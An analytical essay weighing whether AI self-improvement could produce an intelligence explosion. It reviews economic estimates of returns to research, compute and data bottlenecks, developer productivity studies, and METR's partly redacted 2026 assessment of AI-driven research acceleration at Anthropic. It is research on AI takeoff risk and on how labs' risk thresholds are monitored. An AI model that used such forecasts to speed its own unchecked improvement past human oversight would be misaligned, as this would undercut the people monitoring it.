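In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines might come close to the human level, but he objected to the growth that is supposed to follow. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Such growth has to last through several orders of magnitude, and Thorstad argued that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence.

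His most detailed objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first and put nothing back. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty drugs that American regulators approved. In the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of the research behind them fell eighteenfold, and companies made up for this by using far more labour and capital.

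The simple model already includes diminishing returns, represented by β, and they don't prevent an explosion if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency makes a given research effort 29 percent less productive. But it also doubles the research effort, which alone would speed up progress by 52 percent, so software improves about 7 percent faster overall. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* presents the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu as defenders of this reply, who hold that falling research productivity still allows explosive growth if it falls slowly enough.

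The chip example may even count against Thorstad. If capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. To offset the fall in productivity, research effort had to rise about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, well above the threshold of 1. There was no explosion because better chips did not automatically produce more chip researchers. However, AI software may have much lower returns than chips did, and the drug figures show how low returns can fall.

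Thorstad also doubted that AI's past progress fits Bostrom's model. According to *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of his paper, Bostrom suggested that AI's intelligence had been doubling every 18 months. Thorstad replied that better hardware had brought ever smaller gains in intelligence. If intelligence had doubled every two years along with hardware, AI would have become about 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, and it is unclear what that would mean.

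Whether gains are shrinking can depend on the scale used to measure them. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a logarithmic scale, and every additional 400 points multiplies a program's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. The same progress is therefore linear in ratings and exponential in odds. This weakens both Bostrom's claim of steady doubling and the claim that returns have shrunk, unless someone can show which scale matters for AI research.

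Thorstad also cites bottlenecks as a reason for doubt, and Cunningham and colleagues show how a bottleneck can stop an acceleration. Suppose training an AI has two necessary stages that each use 50 hours of computing, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 hours to 55. Making it infinitely efficient cuts the total to 50, so the whole process can never become more than twice as efficient. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, unless AI learns to improve the first stage too. People might be a bottleneck if AI lacks the judgement to choose research projects. Data or computers for experiments might also be bottlenecks.

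Computing power could also limit the value of better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that much past progress came from methods that help most in very large training runs. In an extreme version of their model, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 10, raising algorithm quality from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 leaves capability at 100.

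The paper also replies that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected ever larger runs. If computing power stopped growing, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs. Companies can also spend the revenue from better AI on more chips and data, although that loop is slower. How easily one input can replace another has to be measured, and the one attempt the paper cites was inconclusive.

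The objection that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed and intelligence is correct. Chalmers accepted it, but he thought human brains were unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so machines could still get far beyond them. Ord adds that growth may stop long before it reaches any law of physics. The best possible silicon chips or neural networks may fall far short of what physics allows, and training data may lack much of what an AI would need to learn.

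The risk depends on how far the lowest of these limits is above present systems. A limit at ten times present software efficiency would stop improvement in both worked cases within four doublings, while a limit at a million times would leave room for about twenty. We can't tell from physics which is closer to the truth.

### What to measure

Researchers would need to know nearly the same things for each model: how fast software efficiency is growing inside AI companies, how fast the research effort behind it is growing, and how much extra research each gain in AI capability makes possible. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers,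 twice the computing power, or both. A company could learn more by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power.

Ord proposes that companies report their generation times, and Burtsev proposes tracking how much of the potential gain from AI's work carries over to the next system. Some popular measures are less suitable, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. Ord explains that the time horizon could rise to infinity just because an AI stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, though the AI might still be poor at learning from experience or having new ideas.

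Even good measurements may not settle the question, because they cover only the range of ability that AI has already reached, and returns could rise or fall beyond it. The measurements would also have to be very precise. If researchers measured *r* as 1.0 with a margin of error of 0.2, the result would fit both the worked case in which software efficiency becomes infinite within 15 years and the one in which each doubling takes longer than the last.

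## Estimates from research and compute records

In the simplest model, a software feedback loop speeds up only if *r*, the returns to research, is above 1. No company has yet handed all its research to AI systems, so nobody can observe that loop directly. Economists instead estimate *r* by comparing how fast a technology improved in the past with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

### Research productivity in older industries

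*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and their productivity. An OECD essay explains that the effective number is total research spending divided by a scientist's wage. A firm that spends $30 million a year on research and pays its scientists $100,000 each has 300 effective researchers, even if it employs only 100 people and spends the rest on equipment.

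Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35 percent a year. Sustaining this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so productivity has fallen by the factor of eighteen that Thorstad cited. Asterisk's *Ideas aren't getting harder to find* disputes the general conclusion but calls the chip record perhaps the most compelling evidence for it.

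We can't infer *r* from a fall in productivity. Chip capacity doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, so *r* was about 5 even though productivity fell. If capacity had grown steadily but doubled only twice while effort rose 18-fold, productivity would have fallen just as much, but *r* would have been about 0.5.

### Estimates for software

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho reviewed the methods for estimating returns to research. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input. The hard part is deciding what to count as input and output. Economists have measured research input by money or by full-time researchers, and output by patents or by the productivity of the whole economy. Two earlier reviews of such studies, from outside AI, found that returns diminish only weakly as the stock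 of ideas grows, but that extra researchers duplicate much of one another's work. In the simple model, where *r* is λ/β, the first finding means a small β, which raises *r*, and the second means a λ well below 1, which lowers it.

For software, Erdil and his colleagues found it possible that *r* is above 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe that evidence as imperfect and mixed. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson read the evidence more favourably, concluding in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gave about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would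 fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made two further estimates. For the first, they compared growth in the number of published papers with growth in software efficiency for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. The central estimate of *r* was above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models. But the uncertainty was very large, and the estimates as a whole fell on both sides of 1.

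Papers are a poor measure of research effort, because engineers who train models at AI companies may publish nothing. Ho and Whitfill's second estimate therefore used OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. The growth rates in the table are natural logarithms, so a rate of 1.1 means the quantity triples each year.

| Quantity | Growth rate | Growth per year | Weight in research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
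| Spending on computing | 1.3 | 3.7-fold | 0.67 |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3-fold | 0.33 |
| Software efficiency | 1.1 | 3-fold | – |

The weights are a guess at how OpenAI splits its research spending between computers and people. Research effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15, so *r* is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. The same method gives values of *r* above or below 1, depending on whether the researcher counts papers or a company's staff and computers.

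Ho and Whitfill thought the true value of *r* might be higher, because OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where effort has probably grown more slowly. If total effort grew at a rate of 0.8 instead of 1.15, *r* would be about 1.4. But academic ideas may matter less if few work at the scale of the largest models. The calculation also assumes that software improved at a constant rate, but progress may have sped up when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering.

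All these estimates treat better software as a way to run more AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably change little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a second effect to the model. Better technology still lets a given chip do more research, but it also reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, the ones left to people can delay the rest. Past growth in software efficiency is evidence about the first effect but provides little evidence about how fast the human share will shrink.

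### Researchers or computers

OpenAI's staff and computers grew together, so it is hard to tell which produced the better software. If a laboratory doubles its researchers, its chips and the efficiency of its software every year, the extra researchers may have had better ideas, or the extra chips may have let the same researchers test more ideas. Both explanations fit the record equally well, but they imply different results for a laboratory that uses AI to multiply its researchers while its stock of chips stays the same.

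Economists need to know the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A taxi firm with one car gains nothing from a second driver on the same shift, so the elasticity between drivers and cars is zero. A builder can dig a trench with either twenty labourers or one excavator, so the elasticity between labourers and excavators is high. The table uses a standard formula, with both inputs weighted equally, to show what happens to research effort when a laboratory adds researchers but no computing power.

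| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3-fold | Unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | Unlimited |
| 0.83 | 2.8-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | No change | No change |

Elasticities of 1 and 0.83 give similar results with ten times the researchers, but if the number of researchers is unlimited, only an elasticity of 0.83 implies a ceiling. Observing a laboratory that has grown modestly is therefore a poor way to tell the two apart.

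A ceiling on the speed of software progress can still be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson uses the 0.83 case, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. At that speed, ten years of progress would take four months. Some critics think even this ceiling is too low. They argue that the ratio of researchers to computing power has already changed by orders of magnitude without either input bringing progress to a halt. This argument is weaker if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models, rather than just raw computing power, because the cost of those experiments has risen too.

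Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. They looked at how each company's mix of computing power and staff changed as the relative prices of the two changed. If wages double relative to the price of computing and the company responds by using four times as much computing per employee, the elasticity is 2. If the company doesn't change the mix, the elasticity is 0.

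When they counted computing power directly, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing. When they instead counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

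The two answers come from the same events. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which looks like replacing staff with cheaper computing. But the largest models also grew, so each near-frontier experiment needed more computing. If the price of computing halves and an experiment needs ten times as much of it, the experiment costs five times as much. On this view, the computing needed for each experiment rose in price faster than wages, and companies still spent more and more on it, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

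Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The second calculation therefore assumes that one of its two inputs, the number of near-frontier experiments, never changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The first calculation has better data, but its answer changed when they took account of the size of the largest models, which should not have happened if the calculation were correct. Staff numbers also included people outside research, and many of the wages came from job advertisements and similar sources.

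If the elasticity is above 1, the loop accelerates when *r* is above 1. If it is below 1, explosive growth requires software to become easier to improve as it gets better, in which case a fixed team of people could have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. Ho and Whitfill also considered an elasticity of exactly 1, where adding researchers always helps, but less than adding both researchers and computers. For that case, they multiplied *r* by labour's weight of about one third. This reduced their estimate based on OpenAI's records from 0.96 to about 0.32 and put all their other estimates below 1 too.

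Ho and Whitfill concluded that further analysis of old records would teach less than experiments. A laboratory could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and measure how much each discovers. It could also test whether methods developed on small training runs work on large ones, in which case computing would limit progress less. They admitted that testing a method at the largest scale takes as much computing as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted the whole approach and proposed studying the weaknesses, such as a poor ability to learn from experience, that prevent AI from doing particular research tasks.

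### Naam's calculation

In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a sequel, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he called this estimate a "tentative calibration". He attributed the shortfall to diminishing returns at every step between using more AI and getting better AI.

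Naam's most striking figure comes from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If the relation is a power law, doubling the tokens raises the number of experiments by about 7 percent. In the simple model, doubling AI work doubles research effort, so this step alone would make the loop about ten times weaker.

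Naam also used OpenAI's records of how often its models needed help. Without human intervention, the models completed 86 percent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. By contrast, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that a leading model could complete 80 percent of coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam inferred that real research is much harder for AI than standard tests suggest, though he acknowledged that the two sets of tasks differ.

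The comparison of tokens and experiments has several weaknesses. Experiments need chips, so researchers may have run few extra ones because they lacked computing power, not because AI was unhelpful. A count of experiments also leaves out their quality. If AI helps researchers choose better experiments, progress improves even if the count stays the same. And people use tokens more freely as they get cheaper, so the last million tokens may have gone to much less valuable work than the first.

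Other estimates from the same month are less pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would have to become about 1.7 times as strong, rather than five to ten times. They relied on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which probably exaggerate the benefit of AI. The difference between the two results shows how much the estimate depends on whether the benefit of AI is measured by what engineers report or by what they produce. Naam noted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same.

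His sequel dealt with many AI agents working in parallel. If output grows as a power of the number of agents, doubling the output takes four times as many agents at an exponent of 0.5, 32 times as many at 0.2 and 1,024 times as many at 0.1. Naam thought the best evidence on large teams pointed to even weaker returns, where each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed gain or less. He contrasted this with a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, who assumed that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In the simple model that would put λ at about 1.4, meaning that researchers would help one another more than they got in one another's way.

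The experiments Naam described mostly test whether a group of agents can solve harder problems. A laboratory also has many separate problems, and he accepted that the number of independent jobs completed can grow in proportion to the number of agents. The returns to a million AI researchers therefore depend on how much of AI research consists of separate jobs and how much cannot proceed until someone has a difficult idea.

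The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubted that an explosion was likely. They found that AI progress had sped up, but that each unit had cost more than the last. Using a model of self-improvement, they estimated that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This lowers the odds of an explosion but, like the chip record, does not show that β is larger than λ.

### Data as a bottleneck

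AI progress depends on data as well as researchers and computers. A system that automated its own programming might still lack examples of the other skills it needed. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents this argument from Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. AI research requires skills such as choosing good projects and running enormous computing clusters, and much of what experts know about them exists only in their heads. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting useful data would take months and the first attempt would fail. He expects such delays to add several years to a takeoff.

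Some companies already report a shortage of experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds simulated tasks that AI companies use to train their models. He said there were "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". Red teamers are paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Davidson replied that humans show that learning can require far less data. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to drive a car, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed to train its self-driving cars. If automated researchers found a similarly efficient method, they would need little new data in each field. AI can also produce its own data for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The human example proves that such learning is possible, but not that automated researchers would discover how to do it within months. Reed thinks automated researchers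 would be worst at inventing new methods of this kind.

The role of data also affects the estimates of *r*. If models improved partly because companies paid doctors and programmers to write better examples, some of the gains attributed to researchers came from better data. A company that made a million copies of an AI researcher would not also get a million times as many doctors to write examples. Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments that separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data, and they would think an explosion less likely if most of the gain came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting instead that most algorithmic progress helps models get more out of the same data.

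### How fast algorithms improve

Every estimate of *r* starts from the growth rate of software efficiency, and researchers disagree about that too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that many disputes depend on this rate, including the one over how the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute.

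One way to measure gains in efficiency is to see how much less training is now needed to match an old result. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This measure is clear but narrow, because it leaves out methods that help only very large models and the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions or reason through problems. Other estimates are about threefold a year, and the one that counts every stage of development is tenfold.

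The next table combines these three rates with Ho and Whitfill's figure for the growth of research effort at OpenAI. The middle column assumes that AI researchers can easily replace computing power. The last column assumes an elasticity of exactly 1 and divides by three, as Ho and Whitfill did.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | *r* if labour easily replaces computing | *r* after the computing penalty |
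|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The results differ by a factor of more than seven, even though every row uses the same company's staff and spending. Research effort is also uncertain. If effort across the whole field grew only half as fast as at OpenAI, all six figures would double. Four of them would then be above 1, including the one for tenfold gains after the computing penalty.

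## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure directly how much AI adds to AI research. Records of past spending and staff can't show AI's current contribution, because AI systems added little in those years. The researchers have timed people at work, asked them how much AI helps, counted what they produce and examined one company's internal data. Most of these studies are meant to estimate uplift, which is how much faster a person, team or company works with AI than without it.

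Speeding up one person's work does not necessarily speed up a company's. An engineer who writes a program in half the time may still wait just as long for a training run to finish. The compounding premise requires the whole process of producing better AI to get faster.

### Trials with developers

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to measure how much AI speeds people up, because it compares their speed on similar tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced developers working on open-source software they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by about 20 percent.

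These figures describe the tools of early 2025, and people who already know a program thoroughly have less to gain from help with it. The trial is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports, since experienced people were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

According to *METR’s developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026), when METR tried to repeat the trial, it could no longer form a proper control group because developers had come to rely on AI so heavily that they would not work without it. Time was also harder to measure, because a developer can start an AI agent on one task and work on another while it runs. METR thinks AI is making coding more productive but no longer trusts this design to measure by how much.

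If developers refuse to do some tasks without AI, a trial can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has two tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts the first to 2 hours and doesn't help with the second. If she keeps the first task out of the trial because she might have to do it by hand, the trial measures no speedup, although AI would cut her total time from 20 hours to 12. The 2025 finding of a slowdown is therefore out of date, but the follow-up did not produce an equally reliable replacement. Bowley doubts that anyone could now run a practical controlled experiment, because everyone uses AI.

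### Staff surveys

Companies have mostly relied on asking their staff. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025, and they said they could fully hand over up to 20 percent of their tasks, mainly tedious ones. Later answers were much higher. A discussion on wunan's LessWrong page cites an Anthropic system card, the report a company publishes with a new model, in which heavy users gave a median uplift of two and a mean above three. A few very high answers can produce that difference. If five people answer 1.5, 2, 2, 2 and 8, the median is 2 and the mean is 3.1. One participant in the discussion didn't believe the figures, because METR's trial had shown how easily people overestimate their own uplift.

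METR (2026) surveyed people on how AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the gap between perceived and actual productivity. METR also looked at some respondents' public work and found signs that the highest answers were overstated.

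In May 2026, METR also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing the number of people surveyed, the questions' framing and lack of detail, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions at all. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see.

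METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. A survey might find that AI can't replace a single researcher at a company, even if it makes every researcher there twice as fast. Such surveys can therefore exaggerate how much AI helps individual researchers and still lead a company to underestimate the speed of its research.

By October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The numbers came partly from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called them very weak evidence, because people had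 answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### Counting code

Counting what people produce avoids the errors they make when judging their own speed. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The rate had been constant for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure was almost certainly higher than the true gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code, not its quality.

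Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if each new line of code is as useful as an old one, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have at least doubled researchers' output at Anthropic. An eightfold increase in code need not increase research output eightfold, because coding is only part of a researcher's job.

A simple example shows how he could infer so much from a count of code. Suppose each piece of research needs one day of coding and one day of other work, such as planning and studying the results. If coding became instant, a researcher could finish a piece every day instead of every two days. Research and code would both double, but neither could rise further. Useful code could not increase eightfold under these assumptions, so some of the extra code must be replacing other work. For example, a researcher might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard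 about which one to run. In a common formula that gives coding and other work equal weight, eight times as much code multiplies research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

The answer depends on coding's share of the work. If that share is only a quarter, the same formula gives a 1.7-fold increase. The answer depends even more on whether the extra code is as useful as the old code. A commenter on Kwa's note described how easier coding lets a team test more product ideas, although the team finds good ones about as often as before. Such a team could write much more code without progressing much faster. Kwa presented the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed with it.

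### Research that AI leads

Another measure is the share of research that AI does by itself. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish this share, along with how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power. By Anthropic's measure, Claude "led" less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

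The increase is striking, but the share of work that Claude leads doesn't determine how much faster research gets done. If Claude took over 26 percent of the work that people used to do and finished it instantly, while the rest took as long as before, research would become about 1.35 times as fast. If people instead did the same work as before and Claude added small projects that nobody had thought worth doing, Claude could lead 26 percent of the total without speeding up the important projects at all.

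OpenAI's models usually completed the short research tasks in Naam's calculation without help. A person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the models completed successfully. AI therefore saves researchers a good deal of time on long tasks, but they still have to watch for its mistakes and correct them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could manage without such corrections. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results fit OpenAI's finding that AI helps most when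 someone has already defined the task. A laboratory could still speed up considerably if its researchers chose the questions and left the engineering to AI.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these measures shows whether the models are improving faster. METR investigated this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and records of training compute and algorithmic progress. METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models.

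METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Most of the METR staff on the project shared this judgement, though some disagreement remained.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

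This estimate includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had given 1.7 in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models. Bot Mutiny's unsigned summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1, which would mean little acceleration, to 2.9. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which covers only the uncertainty within one method.

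The result also depends on the baseline. METR warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. If the normal rate was 13 points a year instead of 10, a rate of 19 would be about a 1.5-fold increase. The index also consists mainly of tasks whose answers a program or language model can check. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, contrast these with "messy" tasks that are harder to define. A model could improve very quickly at fixing bugs but slowly at choosing a research project. METR also noted that AECI could understate progress, since it has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the world.

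### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that growth in training compute, the usual explanation for faster progress, was not the cause. Anthropic did use more compute than before, but if training compute quadruples every year, it contributes about the same amount of progress each year. Compute could therefore explain an acceleration only if its growth had sped up, and METR found from Anthropic's figures for training compute in each area that it had not.

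Progress from everything except compute must therefore have sped up by more than the models' overall progress did. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from growing compute and half from better methods and data. If compute still contributes half a year of progress per year, the contribution from methods and data must have tripled to bring the total to two years of progress per year. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising because it would need a remarkable increase in everything except compute.

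METR guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up was due to AI. If the pace has doubled and the causes add together, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra year of progress made each year, and other causes for 0.2. METR thought these other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that more staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted so long. That argument is weaker for breakthroughs, because a new training method can keep producing gains for a year or more while a company learns to use it.

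Researchers told METR that AI was helping them mainly as an assistant. They said it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though they saw "signs of life". This agrees with the evidence from OpenAI and from Kirgis and colleagues. It also means that the reported twelvefold uplift for individuals doesn't necessarily contradict the doubled pace of the company. If a researcher's tasks make up only part of the process, even a very large uplift on those tasks has a limited effect on the whole.

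METR looked for bottlenecks that could stop progress in the next 12 months and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, data, training compute or the compute needed for experiments. The last of these matters because a shortage of compute for experiments is one of the main objections to a software intelligence explosion. But METR was not confident in its assessment, which changed several times as it received more detailed information.

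### The redacted evidence

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR gave Anthropic an approximately 100-page report, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not describe its estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. It also said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the matter.

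Bot Mutiny reports two further details that affect how far readers can rely on that judgement. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. These details matter because the public has little other evidence, though neither suggests that the estimate of progress is wrong.

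Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

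Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. In August it reported publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed the threshold. The estimates were too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold was a matter of judgement.

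### Models the public can use

Evidence from released models points to steadier progress. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace was unchanged apart from one jump, with Claude Mythos. He thought the internal models ruled out this reading.

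The mix of tasks in an index also affects how fast progress appears. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while difficult mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. He would give more weight to Anthropic's index because coding skills matter more for starting a feedback loop. That is reasonable for questions about AI research, but an index weighted towards coding could exaggerate progress in general intelligence if coding improved fastest.

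In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested for acceleration across the field. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models.

People developed the first reasoning models without much help from AI, so an acceleration alone is not evidence that AI is improving itself. METR's baseline period already includes the arrival of these models, so they can't fully explain the later change at Anthropic. But another new method could have had a similar effect, which is one reason the estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the speed-up matters so much.

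### From a doubled pace to a self-sustaining loop

Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense that allows people to take part, is already happening at Anthropic, because Claude contributes to the research that produces the next Claude. METR's findings suggest that this contribution is large enough to affect the company's overall pace. They support one part of the compounding premise, that better AI speeds up AI research. The premise also requires each further improvement to speed up research again, by enough to offset the remaining problems being harder.

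A single year's doubling can't show whether this will happen. Suppose one company's pace of progress jumps to twice the old pace and stays there, while another's rises steadily over the year from the old pace to three times that. Both companies make two years' worth of progress at the old pace in that year. In the next year the first company makes two more, while the second makes four if its pace keeps rising at the same rate. METR compared the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate afterwards, and those averages would be the same for both companies. It did see signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, which would fit the second company better, and it listed them among the reasons its estimate might be too low.

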